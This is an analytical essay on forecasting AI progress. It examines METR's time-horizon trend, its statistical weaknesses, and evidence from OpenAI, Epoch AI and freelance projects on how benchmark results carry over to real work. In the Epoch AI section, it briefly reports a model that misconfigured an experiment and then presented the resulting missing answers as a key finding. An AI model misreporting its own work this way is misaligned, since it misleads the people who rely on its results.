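Newer models can also become more uneven. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what the user wants, a weakness he thought models had left behind. This is one commentator's opinion, though he reports that most feedback from other users was also negative. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the same model first overall on 206 professional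 tasks from 11 fields, but called it bad at software engineering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither of the two top models on Epoch AI's capability index, one of which was Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different ways, either in years or in points. Suppose scores in mathematics and research judgment each rise by 10 points a year, and judgment is two years behind, so the gap is 20 points. If mathematics speeds up to 20 points a year and judgment does the same two years later, judgment will still be two years behind, but the gap will have grown to 40 points. Todd could then be right that the weaker ability is reaching any fixed standard on schedule, even as users find the newest models more lopsided than earlier ones.

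## How far can a trend measured on software tasks be extended?

METR measures AI abilities in human working time, a common unit that makes it easier to work out how far one ability trails another. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's chart of time horizons has become some of the best-known evidence of rapid AI progress. Nearly all the tasks used for the chart involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Forecasters still extend the trend to tasks far longer than METR has tested, and to work that has little to do with software.

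### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Agents generally get the same instructions as the people, and a program marks the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate.

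METR then has an agent attempt every task, usually six to eight times. The suite contains about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β · (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%. In METR's original data β averaged about 0.6, so the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time the task length doubles. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed on 65% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 35% at four-hour tasks and 14% at 16-hour tasks.

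A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An agent with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

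### Why high reliability is so much harder

An agent that succeeds half the time is useful only if its failures do little harm and are easy to notice. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing that by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about a fifth as long.

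| Chance of success | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Times shorter | GPT-5's implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 2.3 | 5 | 28 minutes |
| 90% | 3.7 | 13 | 11 minutes |
| 99% | 7.7 | 200 | 41 seconds |

If horizons double every four months, the 50% horizon leads the 80% horizon by about nine months and the 99% horizon by two and a half years.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded METR's own 80% figure for GPT-5 at the time as 25 minutes. This is close to the figure in the table, but the match shows only that GPT-5's slope was close to the average, because METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same fitted curve. METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations that this can have odd effects. For example, a new model might match its predecessor on short tasks and do better on long ones, with its 50% horizon rising from two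 hours to three and its slope falling from 0.6 to 0.4. Its 80% horizon would then drop from 24 minutes to 16, even though it was no worse at any task.

METR doesn't report a 99% figure, which would be even less certain. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. If the marking program rejected correct work on one task in 50, a perfect agent would score only 98%.

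*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, argues that even the 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. This reasoning holds for a curve that describes a task of typical difficulty. But METR fits its curve to the pooled results of easy and hard tasks, so the slope should already reflect much of this variation, and a tenfold correction looks too large. Even the full correction would shift forecasts by only about a year, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take about a year at recent rates. The reanalysis also puts the effect on timelines at no more than about a year.

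### Nine benchmarks and a self-driving car

In July 2025, METR looked for similar trends outside its own tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* covers nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, contest mathematics, programming, computer use and video, along with data on Tesla's self-driving software. METR ran almost no new experiments and instead combined published scores with measurements or estimates of how long each question would take a person.

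| Domain | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. Software fell near the middle of the range, so the original trend probably wasn't peculiar to METR's own tasks.

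But for many of the benchmarks, METR had only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope. It assumed a slope of 0.6 and solved for the horizon. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions take people 10 minutes, the other half take 160 minutes, and a model scores 90%. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is about 15 hours. If the true slope is 1.2, its horizon is about 6 hours. A wrong slope causes the largest errors when the horizon is far beyond the longest question, as it is in both cases here. METR found this error on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where the true slope was well above 0.6 and assuming 0.6 exaggerated the progress of the best models.

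Some of the human times were also rough estimates. For contest mathematics, METR took the three hours allowed for the AIME's 15 questions and assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. A critic of METR's chart argues in Transformer, an AI news site, that the other benchmarks share the chart's flaws, including guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies train heavily for all of them. If so, ten similar trends are much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations would be. METR partly agrees, noting that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and mark, which makes it easy to improve AI performance on them with reinforcement learning, and that they hardly test the skills of managers and nurses.

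A time horizon can mislead when a task's length is only weakly related to its difficulty for AI, as the video results show. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but the model can't necessarily do 1,000 minutes of human work, because a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video. METR found something similar with freelance programming jobs, where the price of a job hardly predicted whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Extending a time horizon to accounting or nursing therefore requires first checking that the tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

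### What a fifty-fold gap means in years

Computer use was roughly 50 times behind software and reasoning in early 2025. That is log₂ 50, or 5.6 doublings. How long the weaker ability needs to reach the level the stronger one has today depends on its own doubling time:

- 4 months per doubling: 1.9 years
- 12 months per doubling: 5.6 years
- 20 months per doubling, as in self-driving: 9.4 years

Computer use is about two years behind the leading domains, but METR found that its time horizon was doubling at about the same rate. On that trend it would reach their early 2025 level in early 2027. Part of the gap may come from a simple weakness, since OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models also did badly on the other benchmark, WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying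 structure, so clicking probably wasn't the main problem everywhere.

If the stronger ability also grows faster, the gap keeps widening. An ability that doubles every 4 months grows 64-fold in two years, while one that doubles every 12 months grows fourfold, so a 50-fold gap becomes an 800-fold one. A forecaster who assumes a constant lag also assumes that both abilities grow at the same rate. METR had very little evidence about how fast weak abilities grow, because computer use was its only domain with short horizons and OSWorld was its only test of operating a computer by sight.

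### From seven months to less than four

METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months on average between 2019 and early 2025, but growth sped up during that period. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised estimates, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Ord makes essentially the same argument about the compute needed to learn from rewards.

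The agents were also becoming too capable for the test to measure well. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human times for the very long tasks are more often guesses. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

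By June, METR could no longer find software tasks hard enough to put an upper limit on the abilities of the model it was testing, Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest tasks before release. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focused on the wrong measures of success. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, relying partly on information from Anthropic.

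On November 20, METR published a chart with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. That is tenfold growth a year, so the expected slowdown had not clearly arrived. But the interval is wide, covering growth from about fivefold to more than fiftyfold a year.

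The longest tasks in the new suite would take a person about 200 hours, or five working weeks. By naive extrapolation, the horizon reaches that length in July 2027. At 3.6 months per doubling, this implies a horizon of roughly 43 hours in November 2026. Holding that starting point fixed gives these dates for other doubling times, and for a task of 2,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work:

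| Doubling time | Horizon reaches 200 hours | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 4.9 months | October 2027 | February 2029 |
| 7 months, the older trend | March 2028 | February 2030 |

The first column is a fairly safe forecast because it extends the trend by only two or three doublings and stays within the range of tasks that METR has. The 2,000-hour column extends the trend by more than five doublings, and nobody has a test task that long.

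These dates also apply only to tasks with clear instructions and clear scoring. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations give far longer horizons than those seen on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models' judgment is weaker where feedback is slow or unclear. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

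Models are improving at designing evaluations, however. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently, METR's staff may still not want to use an evaluation that meets this bar. Ratings like these show the direction of progress but don't give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Forecasters therefore have a precise trend for the work that is easiest to mark, but know little more than the direction of progress on other work.

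### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

Much of the criticism of METR's chart concerns the length of the horizons, which matters less for forecasting than how fast they grow. If the human completion times for all tasks were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would stay the same.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend in November by treating the human times as uncertain. METR treats the average time of successful attempts as exact, although it may come from only a few people. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed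 by less than 10% in every version. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move the projected date of a 200-hour horizon by about four months either way.

The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the human times for long tasks would then be too short for a typical expert. Suppose the times are right for 10-minute tasks, but a task listed at 10 hours would really take a typical expert 20. A rise in the horizon from 10 minutes to a listed 10 hours would then be 6.9 doublings instead of the measured 5.9, and a measured doubling time of 4 months would really be 3.4 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. A bias in the other direction, such as experts overestimating how long the longest tasks take, would make the true trend slower than measured.

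Another weakness is the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 had their horizons. If an agent passes half of 14 tasks, the standard error is 13 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, that is almost a doubling in either direction, so if the measured horizon is two hours, the true one could easily be just over one hour or almost four. Results on shorter and longer tasks narrow the range somewhat. The post also warns that the topics of the tasks are public, so a company could train for them, perhaps unintentionally. Noise in one model's score has little effect on a trend that covers six years and many models. Training for the topics could distort the trend more, because it would probably affect the newest models most and make recent progress look faster.

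### When the ruler has uneven marks

A time horizon is a good measure of ability only if tasks get harder for AI at a regular rate as they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian, two Berkeley statisticians, checked this using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from the systems' successes and failures, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time humans need.

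Tasks that take people longer were steadily harder for AI over most of the range, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks therefore required much less improvement than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's straight line did on all 12 measures they used.

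METR had guessed in March that allowing for this kind of mismatch was relatively unlikely to push horizons outside their confidence intervals, but it did for some systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Those systems are now old, and the best agents had passed the flat region by 2025. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend. They also estimated each system's general ability on the tasks without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, those estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore track growing ability well but have misleading time labels in part of its range.

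Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising by the same amount with each doubling of task length when tasks take 50, 200 or 2,000 hours. Suppose it rises only a fifth as fast as usual between 50 and 200 hours. Models improving at a steady pace would then cross that range in a fifth of the usual time, and the chart would show a sudden leap. If difficulty rose twice as fast as usual, the same steady improvement would look like a slowdown. To tell either case from a real change in AI progress, forecasters would need to know how difficulty rises with length for these longer tasks.

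### Other curves through the same points

METR draws an exponential trend, which is a straight line on its logarithmic chart. In March 2025 it found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. But *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds that the data don't settle which growth curve is right. That is unsurprising, because plausible curves differ little over a few doublings. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, three doublings would take 10.8 months instead of 12. The seven doublings from 16 hours to about 2,000 hours would take 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

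A ceiling would be equally hard to see. METR rejects a logistic trend, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and because small differences in the data would give very different ceilings. Suppose horizons start at 43 hours, double about every 3.6 months at first, and level off at 1,000 hours. In July 2027 the horizon would be 173 hours, instead of the 200 expected from an exponential trend, and that difference is well within the measurement error. The exponential trend so far is good evidence against a ceiling close to present levels, but almost no evidence for or against one at 1,000 hours.

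Using a fixed success rate also affects the trend. People become less reliable on longer tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines the horizon as the longest task at which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

A made-up example shows why the two rates can differ so much. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.4, while a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and the usual slope of 0.6. The model beats people on tasks shorter than 2 hours. If its horizon doubles to 16 hours, it beats them on tasks shorter than 16 hours, so that limit has doubled three times while the horizon has doubled once. The faster trend can therefore come from the same progress, measured against human success rates that also fall as tasks get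 longer. This makes the trend depend on how accurate those rates are. METR left human success rates out of its software horizons because many of the failures had causes that don't apply to models. If those failures make people look less reliable than they are, models will seem to overtake them too soon.

### Whether very long tasks are many short ones

Cotra argues that very long tasks break into shorter ones. If so, a company could have agents divide a year-long project into pieces of a few days each and work through them. The agents may not need a 2,000-hour horizon to complete the project, so the dates in the 2,000-hour column above could be too late.

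METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could work on them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. There may be few 2,000-hour projects that can't be split into shorter, separate tasks. If so, indivisible tasks of that length would be hard for METR to build, and the horizon would be a less useful guide to what agents can do.

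Whether splitting a long task into pieces helps depends heavily on whether the pieces are checked. An agent with a 43-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should succeed on 78% of attempts at a 10-hour task. If it did 20 such tasks in a row without being able to fix failures, it would get all of them right less than 1% of the time. Its chance of completing a single 200-hour task is about 21% on the logistic curve, so long tasks evidently don't behave like chains of unchecked pieces. Agents probably notice and fix many of their own mistakes.

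Now suppose that a reliable test shows whether each piece works, and the agent gets up to three attempts at each one. If the attempts are independent, it completes a given piece 99% of the time and the whole project about 80% of the time. With good tests, an agent that would usually fail at the project as a single task will usually complete it when it is split into pieces.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have done so in about 60%. If one piece in ten is of a kind the agent always fails, a 20-piece project has only a 12% chance of containing none of them. More attempts won't help with those pieces, so the agent would have to divide them further or find another approach, or a person would have to step in. Someone also has to decide how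 to divide the project and write tests that catch real failures, which is the sort of judgment METR found weakest.

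## How much of a test result carries over to real work?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, both of which someone has to supply in a real job. METR also makes the tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both the agents and the people it times. Most paid work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and familiarity with a particular project. An agent with a time horizon of many hours may therefore still need a lot of help with work that takes a person an afternoon.

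### What tests leave out

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) asked why people still wrote their own email when agents could already do many hour-long software tasks. Models wrote fluent email much faster than people, but a good reply often depends on a conversation from last week, a plan that exists only in the sender's head, or how blunt the sender likes to be. Giving a model this context might mean recording people's conversations at work, which raises privacy problems.

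METR tried to measure some of these differences in its original study. It gave each task a "messiness" score, which counted how many of 16 features of real work the task had, such as an environment that changes while the agent works or results that a program can't fully grade. Agents did worse on the messier tasks.

Test builders also choose tasks with current models in mind. METR acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. If the builders guess well, scores will rise quickly. Nobody selects the tasks in a job that way, and models may take much longer to manage some of them.

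### Code that passes its tests

In 2025, METR found that an agent did much worse when people judged its work than when automatic tests did. METR tested the agent, which ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers judged that none of the passing code was good enough for a project to accept as it stood. The code often lacked tests or documentation, or was poorly written. Fixing a passing submission would have taken a person about 26 minutes on average, roughly a third of the time people took to do the whole task, so the agent still saved some work.

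The sample was tiny. Even if a third of passing code were usable, there would be about a 6% chance that none of seven passing submissions was. METR later asked maintainers to review code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of it. Unlike a human programmer, the agents had no chance to respond to criticism, so some of the rejected code may have needed only small changes.

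If an agent passes half of its tasks and maintainers reject half of what passes, only 25% of its attempts produce usable work. On METR's curve, the success rate falls from 50% to 25% when tasks are 3.6 times as long. Automatic marking can therefore make time horizons look several times too long, even before accounting for missing context.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

AI companies have some of the best data on real work, because their own staff use agents all day. On November 18, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how coding agents were changing its research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents completed a task without human help:

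| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks were whatever the researchers needed done, so OpenAI had no fixed marking scheme. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of September 6, used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded. It left out cases where the outcome was uncertain, which could bias the success rate either way. In that report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so figures from the two reports aren't directly comparable.

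OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If those rates stayed fixed while monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, with serving code making up the rest, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% even though the agents hadn't improved.

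The table could also understate how much the agents improved. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, and tasks within each time band may also have become harder or vaguer.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly despite these failure rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median researcher's agent use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. Researchers who were interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2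 Astra.

### Naam's ratios

Three days after OpenAI's report, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used its data to criticize forecasts based on METR's chart. He compared how long a task models can complete with 80% reliability on benchmarks with how long a task they can complete at the same reliability inside companies. By his calculation, the benchmark figure is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He took Google's figure from data published with Gemini 4 Argon.

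Those ratios compare estimates for matching models. Naam also reports a larger gap, using the best models available on September 1. He puts their benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These multiples imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's two time bands allow a rough check. Taking 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as the middle of the bands (on a logarithmic scale), and drawing METR's type of curve through the success rates, gives these horizons:

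| Success without help | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close enough to Naam's 12 to suggest that he has OpenAI's side about right.

The benchmark side is less reliable because Naam didn't use measured horizons. He converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's units, so any error in the conversion changes the ratio. METR's November trend implies a 50% horizon of about 26 hours at the start of September. With the usual slope, the 80% horizon would be about 5 hours, a fifth of Naam's 26.7, which would cut his ratio from 133 to about 26. His model-matched ratio of 33 holds up much better. If he used the same 12 minutes for it, it implies a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours, not far from the 5 hours based on METR's trend.

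Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure. On these figures, that objection matters a lot for the ratio of 133 but much less for the ratio of 33.

Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies whose data he used. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's latest rate Anthropic would have to be 18 months ahead of OpenAI to explain the gap. That seems unlikely, since the two companies' best models are the top two on Epoch's index. The Rundown AI reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. Nobody can convert that figure into an unaided success rate, and outsiders don't have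 a better one because METR's assessment of Anthropic is redacted in places.

The third objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible. An experiment may rest on a false idea, or the agent may lack permission to use a file. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. That raises the required odds of success from 4:1 to 16:1, which makes the measured 80% horizon five times shorter on METR's usual curve. If 20% were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at every remaining task to reach 80%. The 50% horizon is the better number to compare because 15% impossible tasks would make it only about 1.5 times shorter. METR's trend implies a 50% horizon of about 34 hours in mid-October, roughly 15 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes.

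Much of the remaining gap could come from a difference in how METR and OpenAI measure task length. METR times people who are new to a project. In its original study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on a few of METR's own coding tasks. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a job that counts as two hours at OpenAI could count as ten or more on METR's scale. An employer would still see the gap, because its staff know the code. But part of the gap would be due to how much faster experienced staff work, and wouldn't necessarily mean that the agents had failed at work they could do in a test.

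### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work its staff do regularly, including planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round of tests. Models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI graded their output against the requirements it sets for employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

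The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Even with many examples of Epoch AI's house style, Fable 5.1 put far too much into a chart that a human designer kept simple.

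In the November round, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Hong gives GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 an average 17 points higher, although the two models are about equal on Epoch AI's index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to check their own work may not help much.

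A model can score 82% on a test and still complete few real tasks to the required standard. If a task has ten independent requirements and the model meets each one 82% of the time, it meets all ten 14% of the time. At 95% per requirement, that rises to 60%. People can therefore miss large improvements until the model becomes reliable enough to be given the task.

Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped chart-making from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task. Dropping tasks that models have mastered holds down the average score, so a flat average in future rounds wouldn't prove that progress had stopped.

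### Freelance projects

Epoch AI's tasks come from one research organization. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, covers 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in 23 fields, such as architecture, video and product design. Human graders compare an AI agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them.

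In the first results, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Work below a professional standard made up 45.6% of the failures, and incomplete or malformed files 35.7%. These models are more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but they are still useful for estimating how wide the gap was in 2025.

The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. METR's curve predicts that GPT-5, with a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, would succeed on 20% of 11.5-hour tasks. A success rate of 1.7% corresponds to a horizon of about 6 minutes, roughly 20 times shorter. Much of that difference probably comes from the subject matter, since GPT-5 was much better at code than at video or architectural drawings.

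### A fixed delay or a slower trend

As with computer use, a constant gap between test results and real work only delays the trend, by about 18 months if Naam's 33-fold figure is right. If AI improved more slowly at real work than on tests, the delay would grow every year.

In the comments on Ho's essay in 2025, Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original study, predicted that tasks closer to economic output would be "a constant factor harder but improve at similar rates". Another commenter expected them to improve more slowly.

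OpenAI's figures fit either prediction, depending on which success rate you use. In the calculation above, the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes in seven months, doubling every five months. That is a little slower than METR's central estimate of 3.6 months and just outside its range. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, and at that rate would take about 19 months to double. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, and concludes that the gap is widening.

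The slow figure is sensitive to small errors, though. Both of OpenAI's bands have success rates below 50%, so calculating an 80% horizon from them requires extending the curve to much shorter tasks. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, and the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and would have doubled in less than eight months. A two-point error is plausible when the task mix is changing. Data on short tasks would give a much better estimate.

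The forecast for reliable work depends heavily on which doubling time is used. Going from 16-minute tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour working week requires about seven doublings. At METR's rate, agents would reach 80% success on week-long tasks around the end of 2028. At 19 months per doubling, they wouldn't reach it until the late 2030s.

The 50% horizons give some support to the idea that horizons are shorter on real work than on tests by a constant factor. The gap was about 20-fold for GPT-5 on freelance projects in 2025 and about 15-fold at OpenAI in October 2026, so it doesn't appear to have grown. But those are different kinds of work, and agents may suit AI research better than freelance design. A fixed share of impossible tasks, or a fixed difference between new and experienced workers, would also shorten horizons without slowing their growth.

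AI progress will probably be slower in some jobs than in others. Epoch AI found that progress had recently sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to grade. Gains may also differ between models. Between Epoch AI's October and November rounds, Anthropic's top score rose by 17 points while OpenAI's stayed the same, though two rounds a few weeks apart can't establish a trend.

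For now, a constant factor is a reasonable starting assumption for software and AI research at 50% success. The assumption is much less secure at 80%, and there is hardly any evidence about the rate for other jobs. OpenAI could test it by giving its October agents the same tasks that researchers delegated in March and having people judge the results. Any improvement would then come from the agents, because the tasks and the researchers' choices would be the same.

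## When does the weakest ability decide the outcome?

Forecasters still have to combine good forecasts for each ability to predict the outcomes people care about, and the right way to combine them depends on the outcome. AI can replace a worker only when it is good enough at every skill the job requires, so the weakest of those skills determines when that happens. The total benefit to the economy depends on all the abilities, weighted by how much work uses each one. If any one of several skills is enough to create a danger, the danger depends on the strongest of them.

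Suppose a tester scores two AI systems on the five skills a job requires, and a competent professional would get 100 on each:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 250, 160, 100, 70, 20 |
| Lowest | 100 | 20 |
| Average | 100 | 120 |
| Highest | 100 | 250 |

Only System A could replace the professional, but System B might be worth more to the economy, and it would be far more dangerous if its best skill were breaking into computers. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) observes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this choice tends to match their view of how capable AI is.

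### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A bottleneck task is a part of a job that AI does badly and that limits how much the rest of the job gains. If AI does a share *s* of the job's working time *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the worker's output is multiplied by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI instantly does the tasks that take up 80% of a worker's time, the worker can spend the whole day on the other 20% and produce five times as much. If AI does 95%, the worker can produce up to twenty times as much.

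| Share of time AI takes over | Output if AI is ten times faster | Output if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The last few percent matter most when AI is very fast. But people often have to check AI's work, which keeps them in the middle column. If a task used to take ten hours and checking AI's version takes one, AI can speed up the task at most tenfold, however quickly it writes.

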